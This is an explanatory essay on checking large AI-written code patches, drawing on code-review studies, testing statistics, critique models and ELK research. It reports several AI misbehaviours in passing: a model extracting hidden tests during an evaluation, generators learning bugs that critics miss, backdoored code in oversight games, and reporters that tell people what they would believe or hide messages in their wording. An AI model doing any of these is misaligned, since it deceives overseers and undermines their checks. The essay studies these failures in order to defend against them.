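Evidence from ordinary code review mostly suggests that reviewers find proportionally fewer problems in larger changes. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco that ended in 2006. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change had more than 200 lines, and they also found fewer when they read faster. The article advises against reviewing more than 400 lines at once or faster than about 500 lines an hour.

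Nobody knew how many defects there were, so this isn't a detection rate. Large changes may contain fewer defects per line, for instance if much of the code is repetitive. The analysis also came from the company that sold the reviewing software. Still, later research points the same way. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2019 experiment that found reviews of smaller changes more effective.

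Whether reviewers catch a defect may depend more on how many places a change touches than on its length. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Of nine factors that differed between the two groups, the number of directories the change affected best predicted whether the defect was caught. Reviewers were more likely to miss it when the change affected more directories, and more likely to catch it when the review took longer. A change spread over many directories probably interacts more with code that the reviewer isn't looking at.

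Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 multi-file changes to open-source projects. Each additional file reduced the odds of a given file getting a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. *Does Order Matter?* also cites an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

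But bugs did not rise steadily as comments fell. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, more than 60% of files were buggy in changes to two or three files, 35% in changes to ten, and more than 59% in changes to twenty or more. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, and caution against treating ten files as an ideal. The measure is rough, since it labels 57% of all files as buggy and must include many fixes for older problems. Overall, the number of files in a change was only weakly related to later bugs.

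*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, from before AI wrote much code, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. The paper adds that reviewers can often comment on names or readability from the changed lines alone, but need to understand the whole change to find errors in what the program does. So we should expect reviewers of large patches to miss wrong behaviour more than poor style.

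### More code for each reviewer

AI systems also increase the amount of code that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studied the company that had told its programmers to double their output. In April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

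| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that humans approved without a comment stayed at about half. The share that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the researchers say they cannot rule out some loss of quality, because such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company encouraged its programmers to use AI tools heavily and set no limit on that use, so other companies may have changed less.

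*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes probably contain AI code too, because people can use AI without leaving a trace. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say. But the rate fell by more than half in both groups, which would be surprising if reviewers were reading each line as closely as before.

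These figures matter for Christiano's proposal to send back whatever is unclear, because a reviewer has to read a patch to notice that it is unclear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI code than with human code, so some reviewers seem to ask for changes. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated changes get no review. At the company with the doubled target, AI-labelled changes did not go through more rounds than others.

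### When the generator is more capable than its overseer

A generator that can write larger patches is usually more capable in other ways, so the maintainer's disadvantage in skill may grow as the patches do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of a gap in ability by having AI models play games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an attacker.

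Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings as a guard and as an attacker in each game, to measure how much general ability helped each side.

Backdoor Code is the game most like code review. The attacker changes a program so that it passes its tests but gives a wrong output for an input the attacker chose. The guard reads the code and decides whether it is suspicious. In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text chooses between two opposing arguments. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

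Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of guards would do. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeeded 70% of the time, for example, the chain would succeed 49% of the time. They calculated the chance of success for an attacker with a general rating 400 points above the first guard's, using the best number of steps:

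| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chance generally falls as the gap widens. The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

These are projections from lines fitted to the games, and they assume that the lines never level off. In the games played, even the strongest attackers in Backdoor Code did not win much more than half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the guard than those of weaker attackers, so the experiment gives little evidence that more capable models were better at hiding flaws.

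The models are also old now, and Engels and colleagues told them to act as attackers. A coding agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone would presumably be easier to oversee, given the same gap in ability between it and its overseer.

### Asking for a simpler structure

The maintainer can't do much about the generator's ability and can add only so many hours of review. She has more control over how many interactions a patch contains, because she can refuse patches with too many. CDO buyers could have made a similar demand. Arora and colleagues show that tamper-proof designs are possible in their simple model. One commenter on the Princeton post suggested that buyer and seller assign loans to pools with a random number generator that both can inspect.

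Suppose a 100-part patch consists of ten modules of ten parts each, and each module affects the others only through a single connection point. There are then 450 pairs within the modules and 45 pairs of connection points, for a total of 495 pairs instead of 4,950. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw falls from 99.3% to 39%. At a minute per pair, checking all 495 takes about eight hours.

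Splitting the same 100 parts into ten small patches does not have this effect if any part can still affect any other, because splitting alone removes no interactions. Each ten-part patch contains 45 pairs, so the ten reviews show the maintainer 450 pairs in total. The other 4,500 pairs join parts of different patches, so she never sees both parts in one review. Smaller patches may still hold her attention better.

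The modules also have to be separate in practice. Some of the cells that mattered in Thompson's circuit had no visible connection to the output. In software, two modules that never call each other can still write to the same file. The maintainer could prevent this by having the operating system let only one module write users' files. She could then check the permissions, which she can see, instead of trying to confirm that no other module contains code that overwrites those files.

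Such restrictions may make the program slower or rule out some features, and the agent may not be able to write every change this way. To see how large these drawbacks are, she could ask for both a restricted and an unrestricted version of a few patches. The restrictions help only with flaws that need access to something she can withhold. The module that is allowed to write files can still save them in the wrong order, but she has far less code to read when looking for that mistake.

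## Finding hidden attributes with tests and simulations

Even if only one module can write files, the maintainer still has to find out whether it writes them safely. She can start two saves at once, then open the file to see whether it is intact or damaged. This makes data loss a visible attribute for that pair of saves. The test gives no direct information about the pairs she didn't try, so she needs to know how much evidence a run of clean results provides about them.

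### The rule of three

Suppose she picks pairs of saves at random from those that occur in ordinary use, and each has the same small chance p of losing data. If the trials are independent, all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

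When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n random trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above this bound, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

If one input in 1,000 triggers a bug, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Raising the chance of catching it to 95% takes about 3,000 tests.

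We can put these figures into the earlier formula for the residual flaw rate. If 17.6% of her chosen patches have such a bug and she runs 1,000 tests on each (a detection rate of 63%), 7.3% of the patches she accepts will still have one. With 3,000 tests on each, about 1% will.

A bound that sounds low may still allow a lot of damage. If her users make a million risky pairs of saves a day, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with up to 1,000 losses a day. She would need 3 million clean tests to bring the bound down to one a day. The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones she tested. If she tested small files and her users mostly save large ones, she has learned little about the risk to her users' files.

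### Random, targeted and property-based tests

Random tests rarely find bugs with very rare triggers. If only one exact value out of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) triggers a bug, a tester would need roughly 13 billion random tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A programmer who suspects that value can find the bug with one targeted test.

She can target timing too. If a save has 50 steps, she can pause it after each step and run a second save to completion. Those 50 tests cover every such interruption, which might take millions of attempts with random timing. But they don't cover a power cut halfway through a save, which she would have to think of and test separately. The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests, because she didn't draw them at random from ordinary use.

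In property-based testing, she writes down a rule that should hold for every input, such as "opening a saved file returns exactly what the user saved". A program then generates inputs and checks whether any of them break the rule. She doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input, so she can test far more inputs than she could write by hand. These programs often generate extra awkward inputs, such as empty files and very long names, which tends to find bugs sooner. But 3/n is then a bound on the failure rate for the program's inputs, and the rate for her users may be very different.

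A weak rule will also miss bugs, however many inputs the program tries. If the rule requires only that the file opens, a file with half its contents missing will pass.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The tests themselves can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks that uses two sets of tests like the maintainer's. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular implementation that the task description didn't specify, and others checked for features it didn't mention.

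The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because models had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 tasks have this fault. The audit doesn't show how much higher the share could be.

Tests can also have the opposite fault and accept wrong solutions. An audit of tasks that models fail is a poor way to find this fault, because it would mostly make models succeed. It matters more to the maintainer, because her users may lose their data if a test accepts a bad patch, whereas she only needs another attempt if it rejects a good one.

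### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a more general way that a sound test can mislead. It distinguishes the claim (what somebody asserts), the artefact (what the tool runs or checks) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A good tool's verdict is reliable about the artefact, but the tool cannot check whether the artefact matches the claim.

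The maintainer might claim that simultaneous saves never lose data. The artefact is a test script that starts two saves and compares the file's length before and after. If the bug scrambles the contents without changing the length, the script will correctly report that the length is unchanged, even though data was lost. The last three rows of the table follow Eigner and colleagues, and the first row applies their distinction to software tests.

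| Tool | What a favourable verdict establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program did what the tests require on the inputs tried | Whether other inputs fail, and whether the tests require the right thing |
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the author's claim |
| Statistical software | The results are right for the data and model it received | Whether these are the data and model that the author describes |
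| Physical simulator | The solution is right for the simplified model | Whether the model and its settings are the ones claimed |

Someone who claims that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37 could mean exactly 37/100 or a rounded figure, and only she can say which. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Of three mathematical tools run on both versions of the claim, two refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one. The third was inconclusive on both.

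If an AI system misreads the claim in the same way for several tools, the tools will agree and can all miss the same problem. One useful check is to change something that should affect the result and run the tool again. For example, the maintainer could deliberately put the two file operations in the wrong order. If her test still passes, it doesn't check their order.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

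On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

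A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One of the withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that counts only the serious errors found within a day, so it can't be used to estimate the true flaw rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of proofs, which have no Lean check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

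The share of published results that are wrong depends partly on how many problems the model attempted. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems. For 1% of the other 3,700, it writes a wrong proof that nobody at the company catches. Then 37 of the 337 published results, or 11%, are wrong, even though the model rarely produces a convincing error. A Lean check of the right statements would remove all 37. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders make this kind of estimate with real figures.

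Whether a manuscript has Lean code is a visible attribute, but the code may prove something other than the manuscript's main theorem. The post by the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The Xena Project adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would have been wrong about 13% of the time, or more if some of the other 252 have subtler mismatches.

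Even when the code states the right theorem, its proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the written one was still wrong.

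Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves a weaker result. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

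Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants. A reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof after checking its statement, but one who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't rely on that step, because nobody has checked it. The maintainer is usually like the first reader, because she cares whether the patch saves files correctly, not whether the agent's explanation of it is right.

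DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They argue, as they did in 1979 with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that a flood of unread proofs uses up the attention this takes. This is a good objection to treating the manuscripts as finished contributions to mathematics, but it is less convincing as a reason to doubt that the theorems are true. Readers miss errors in long proofs, and a machine check of a correctly stated theorem is no less reliable when the proof is tedious. Somebody still has to read each statement, though, which is a lot of work with hundreds of manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College looked at 30 of them in his own field. He found seven relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean.

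### Simulating side effects and later costs

Testing a patch by itself can't show what it does to other people's software. The maintainer could build a small simulation with a copy of her program, a copy of the program that reads its files every night, and a clock that runs through a month in an hour. If the patch changes the file format, she will see the nightly program fail. She could also estimate how much trouble duplicated logic would cause later by having an agent make twenty typical changes to each of the four patched versions, then comparing how long the changes took and how many bugs they introduced.

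A simulator can show only what its builders put into it. Suppose her simulated disk always completes writes in the order it received them, while real disks sometimes reorder them. A bug that depends on reordering will never appear in the simulation. After 3 million clean simulated saves, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at one in a million, but only for the simulated disk, and running the simulation longer won't give a bound for a real one.

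This happened with the rating models before 2008, which assumed that house prices would keep rising. Thompson's evolved circuit is a harder case because nobody knew what to include. An ordinary simulation of a digital chip would have left out the stray physical effects that the circuit relied on, so it would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The twenty simulated changes have the same weakness, since the maintainer can already imagine people wanting them.

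She can compare the simulator's results with her records of real events. If it fails to reproduce the last ten data-loss incidents, she shouldn't trust it about the next one. Reproducing all ten would give her some reason to trust it for similar failures, though her builders may have added the relevant details because of those incidents.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tests and simulations sample a few cases, while a proof can cover every case in a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If certainty isn't possible, the verifier may instead prove an upper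 limit on the probability of harm.

For the maintainer's patch, the world model would describe how disks, the operating system and power cuts behave. The specification might require that at least one complete copy of the user's file exists at every moment. A proof would then cover every timing of every pair of saves, which no number of random tests could do.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about AI in the physical world would at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods, because biology and human behaviour are too complicated to model exactly and nobody could collect enough data about the present state of the world to use an exact model. Supporters can answer that a cautious model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it could allow for any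 order of disk writes without predicting which order will occur. This works well for disks, but a model of people's reactions to a new product that was loose enough to be certainly true would probably allow almost anything, so little could be proved from it.

Writing proofs was once a large part of the difficulty, but AI systems have become much better at it since 2024. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean checked the proof and declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. No person could read the proof, but the part of Lean that checks proofs is small. Programmers have written versions of this checker in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the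 others.

This helps the verifier but does little for the other two parts. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis says and can state it in a few lines. A full specification of "this patch harms nobody" would be very long and would have to include harms that nobody has listed. Guaranteed safety therefore looks practical for narrow attributes such as data loss, where a person can read and criticise the specification, but still remote for side effects in general.

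### Drug problems found after approval

Real-world tests avoid errors that come from a simulator, but they can still miss rare or late effects. Drug trials are the best-studied example. Regulators require companies to test a new drug on people before selling it, and keep watching for problems afterwards.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The affected drugs had their first event a median of 4.2 years after approval.

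The rule of three explains part of this. If none of 1,000 trial patients has a certain reaction to a drug, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 cases among the first million users. The length of trials explains another part, since a six-month trial can't show what happens after four years. Trials also often exclude people who are very old or have several illnesses, though doctors may later prescribe the drug to them.

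Most of these drugs stayed on the market, and many were presumably still worth taking with the new warning, so the 32% isn't a rate of bad approvals. But it is a high figure for products that had passed some of the most careful testing done before adoption, and it includes only problems that the FDA noticed and acted on. The maintainer's tests are far less thorough, so she should expect to learn about some flaws only from use, which is a reason to adopt a patch in stages.

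### Held-out tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests did not influence the patch. Suppose an agent can see her 3,000 test inputs and revises its patch until it handles all of them. The patch could in principle work on only those inputs and fail on all others, so passing the tests would put no limit on the failure rate. Training the generator on the tests can gradually have a similar effect, since it may learn tricks that work only on them.

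A sound checker doesn't prevent this, because selection can still favour artefacts that pass the check without matching the claim. Eigner and colleagues point out that when an AI system keeps revising a Lean translation until Lean accepts it, the process rewards changing the author's argument as much as translating it. The result might be a valid proof of an easier theorem than the author's.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, which developers keep out of the generator's training and out of the agent's reach while it works. If an agent passes 98% of the visible tests and only 70% of held-out tests of the same kind, a good part of its success was specific to the tests it could see. For random and property-based tests, the maintainer can easily get held-out inputs by generating new ones after the agent submits its final patch, and the rule of three then applies again.

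Tests that people write by hand are harder to keep secret. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden tests during METR's evaluation, so the maintainer should store her tests on a machine that the agent can't access. Published tests may also end up in training data. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, so a model may pass by remembering the answer.

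Held-out tests become less reliable the more they are used. Suppose a flawed patch has a 5% chance of passing them by luck. If the maintainer tries 20 such patches, and their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If she also sends back the list of failed tests each time, the agent can fix only those cases, and after enough rounds the held-out tests are no different from visible ones. To limit these problems, she can report only "pass" or "fail", cap the number of attempts, and keep a final set of tests that she runs once.

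Like seeded defects, held-out tests cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of.

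## Finding hidden attributes with critique models

A critique model, or critic, is an AI system that points out possible flaws in a proposal, including some that nobody thought to test for. It only has to point to a flaw that the maintainer can confirm, not prove that a patch is good.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. A critique model pointed out that an attacker could get past this check with a similarly named folder. A reader who had missed the problem could confirm it in a minute by creating a folder called /safedir2 and asking the function to open a file in it.

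### Bugs that both the maintainer and the critic miss

Out of every 1,000 patches the maintainer chooses, 912 pass her own review, and 88 of these (9.6%) still have the data-loss bug. Suppose she runs a critic on the 912, confirms every bug it finds, and gets no false alarms. If the critic catches half of the bugs she missed, she rejects 44 more patches. Of the 868 left, 44 still have the bug, so her residual flaw rate is 5.1%.

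This is the expected result if the critic catches half of all bugs, independently of which ones she catches. But a critic can catch half of all bugs without helping her at all:

| Which of the 176 bugs the critic catches | Bugs left | Residual flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 88 that she also catches | 88 | 9.6% |
| Half of those she catches and half of those she misses | 44 | 5.1% |
| The 88 that she misses | 0 | 0% |

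Testing the critic alone on planted defects would give a score of 50% in all three rows. To distinguish the rows, the colleague who plants the defects can have the maintainers review the patches first, then test each critic only on the defects the maintainers missed.

The best critic for her may be one that finds more of the bugs she misses, even if it finds fewer bugs overall. Suppose critic A catches 90% of the bugs she catches and 10% of those she misses, or 50% in total. Critic B catches 20% of the bugs she catches and 50% of those she misses, or 35% in total. A would reduce her residual flaw rate to 8.8%, and B to 5.1%.

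### Early critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws. Paid workers wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Other workers then reviewed the summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. These reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques, so the critiques helped them find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. The reviewers didn't seem to be accepting bad critiques, since the workers who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid with the model's help and 73% without it.

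Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to generate answers, to discriminate (tell whether an answer has a flaw) and to critique (say what the flaw is). To put these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question, then measured the quality of an average answer, the answer the model rated less likely to be flawed, and the answer whose critique a person judged less serious.

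Choosing by either method generally beat the average answer. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and a logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. The models therefore seemed to recognise some bad summaries without being able to say what was wrong with them. They may have relied partly on indirect clues, such as the style of a worker whose summaries tended to be poor. If a critic tells the maintainer only that a patch is probably flawed, she has no specific flaw to confirm, although she could read the patch more carefully.

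These models had learned only by imitating people, and the summaries were fairly easy to check. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI worked with code instead and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, described each one, and then rated critiques of the altered code. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also wrote critiques, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, though somebody had already caught these errors.

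The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to look again, and in 24% of these cases people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so it isn't an error rate for all the answers rated flawless.

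Critics that reported more problems caught more bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a search that scored several candidate critiques and added a bonus for each passage a critique commented on. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer invented ones. But the code samples were short and the experiments did not include bugs spread over many lines, so they provide little evidence of how critics would handle a 100-part patch.

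### A second opinion from another model

The maintainer could use a different model as the critic from the one that wrote the patch. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 itself and three models from other developers, of which GPT-5.4 did best. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found.

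| Reviews | Planted errors matched | Share of the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| One by the same model, in a new session | 56 | 37.3% |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42.7% |
| Two by the same model | 64 | 42.7% |
| One by each | 85 | 56.7% |

The first review by the same model missed 94 errors. On a second review, that model found 8 of them (9%), while GPT-5.4 found 29 (31%) and missed the other 65. GPT-5.4 would have found about 40 if its misses had been independent of the first reviewer's. If critics caught the same shares of the bugs the maintainer misses, her residual flaw rate would fall from 9.6% to 8.9% with a second review by the same model and to 6.9% with GPT-5.4.

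The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from it being a different model. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, one review by each model found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, but the difference is not significant. For code, the same model scored at least as well as the others on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. Other models had the clearest advantage on the tutorials.

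The measurements are also rough. Song did not check the matcher by hand. The matcher compared the reviewers' words with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the same model's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. It may therefore have missed some of their correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of a different model. The same model's results also varied between runs, from 29 to 56 errors.

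When the generator was asked to check its work a second time in the same session, it found 22.7% of the errors on average, compared with 27.1% when it was asked once in a new session. The repeated check also raised more false alarms.

Models from different developers may share many mistakes too. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a more capable critic is not necessarily more independent.

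### AI and human reviews of scientific papers

In the study of reviews of Nature-family papers, the 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers was correct, whether it was significant and whether it gave enough evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares three AI systems, which could read each paper's files and code, with the best and worst human reviewers of each paper.

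| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

On the last measure, GPT-5.2 was significantly better than the top-rated humans, and the other two systems did not differ significantly from them. But each AI system could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so the AI systems may have looked better by giving only their strongest points. The scientists apparently also knew which reviews came from AI. The AI systems' typical mistakes included misunderstanding the methods of a subfield, losing track of material in long papers and overstating minor issues.

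No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI criticisms, and 82% of these were correct. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did (26%).

Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the human criticisms, less than the 61% expected if each independently had a 27% chance of raising any given one. Some of this shortfall would probably occur with any three reviewers, because some criticisms are harder to think of than others. But two AI reviewers also made the same point in 21% of the pairs of criticisms compared, while two human reviewers did so in 3%. Human reviews were longer, which produces more pairs that don't match, so the real difference is smaller. A maintainer with one AI critic may therefore gain more from adding a human specialist or a different kind of test than from adding a second AI critic.

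None of this gives a detection rate, because nobody knew all the flaws in the papers.

### Wrong critiques and generators that learn to avoid the critic

False alarms take time to check. In Song's experiment, only about 28% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error. If the maintainer spent ten minutes on each finding, she would spend about 35 minutes for each planted error she confirmed. Some of the other findings may have been real flaws that nobody planted, so the time per real flaw could be lower. The severity labels would not save her much time, because reviewers from other developers rated 70% of their matched findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the unmatched ones.

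A wrong critique can do more damage if it persuades her. Suppose the critic catches half of the bugs she missed, but its mistaken warnings also lead her to reject 20% of the sound patches. Her residual flaw rate is then 6.3% instead of 5.1%, and she has rejected about 165 good patches out of every 1,000. She might also introduce a bug by changing code that was correct. She can guard against this by asking the critic for an input that makes the program fail, then running the program on that input herself. This works less well for flaws such as poor maintainability, which no single run can demonstrate.

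A critic can also become less useful if developers train the generator to produce patches that it doesn't criticise. The generator may learn to write fewer bugs, or it may learn to write bugs that the critic can't detect. In the worst case, it writes as many bugs as before but the critic catches none, and the maintainer's rate returns to 9.6% even though the critic reports fewer problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models got better at criticising their own answers even as those answers became harder to criticise. They did not know whether this would continue if reinforcement learning trained both the generator and the critic. Developers could check by keeping a second critic out of training and testing whether it finds flaws that the first no longer reports.

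### Asking the generator

The maintainer could also ask the agent that wrote a patch whether the patch can lose data. If the agent has information about the bug, a truthful answer would reveal the bug. But people can reward truthful answers directly only when they can tell which answers are true. Getting a model to report the information it has when people can't tell whether its answers are true is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

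Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the problem with a diamond monitored by a camera. One AI model predicts what the camera will show, and a second, the reporter, uses the first model's internal state to answer people's questions. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. A "direct translator" reporter answers that the diamond is gone, because the predictor's internal state implies this. A "human simulator" reporter answers that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would believe so.

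When people can see what happened, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. Training could therefore produce either one, and it may favour the human simulator if that is simpler. Similarly, an agent might learn to answer "no" whenever the maintainer would find no bug, rather than whenever there is no bug.

The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had listed, but described new ways they could fail.

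One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or the camera is showing a fake. But a reporter could earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers.

Another proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in answers. In a series of robberies, the screen might go up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would then suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", although the robbery has barely changed. But a predictor might store its information as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect. A direct translator would then change its answers abruptly too.

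A third approach was to reward reporters whose answers help another AI system with some task. A reporter could then pass hidden information to that system through its choice of words while still giving people false answers.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would, so asking the agent is still worthwhile. If the agent explains how a patch can lose data, the maintainer can check the explanation. But she learns little from an answer that the patch is safe unless she has measured how often such answers are wrong.

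### Debate and obfuscated arguments

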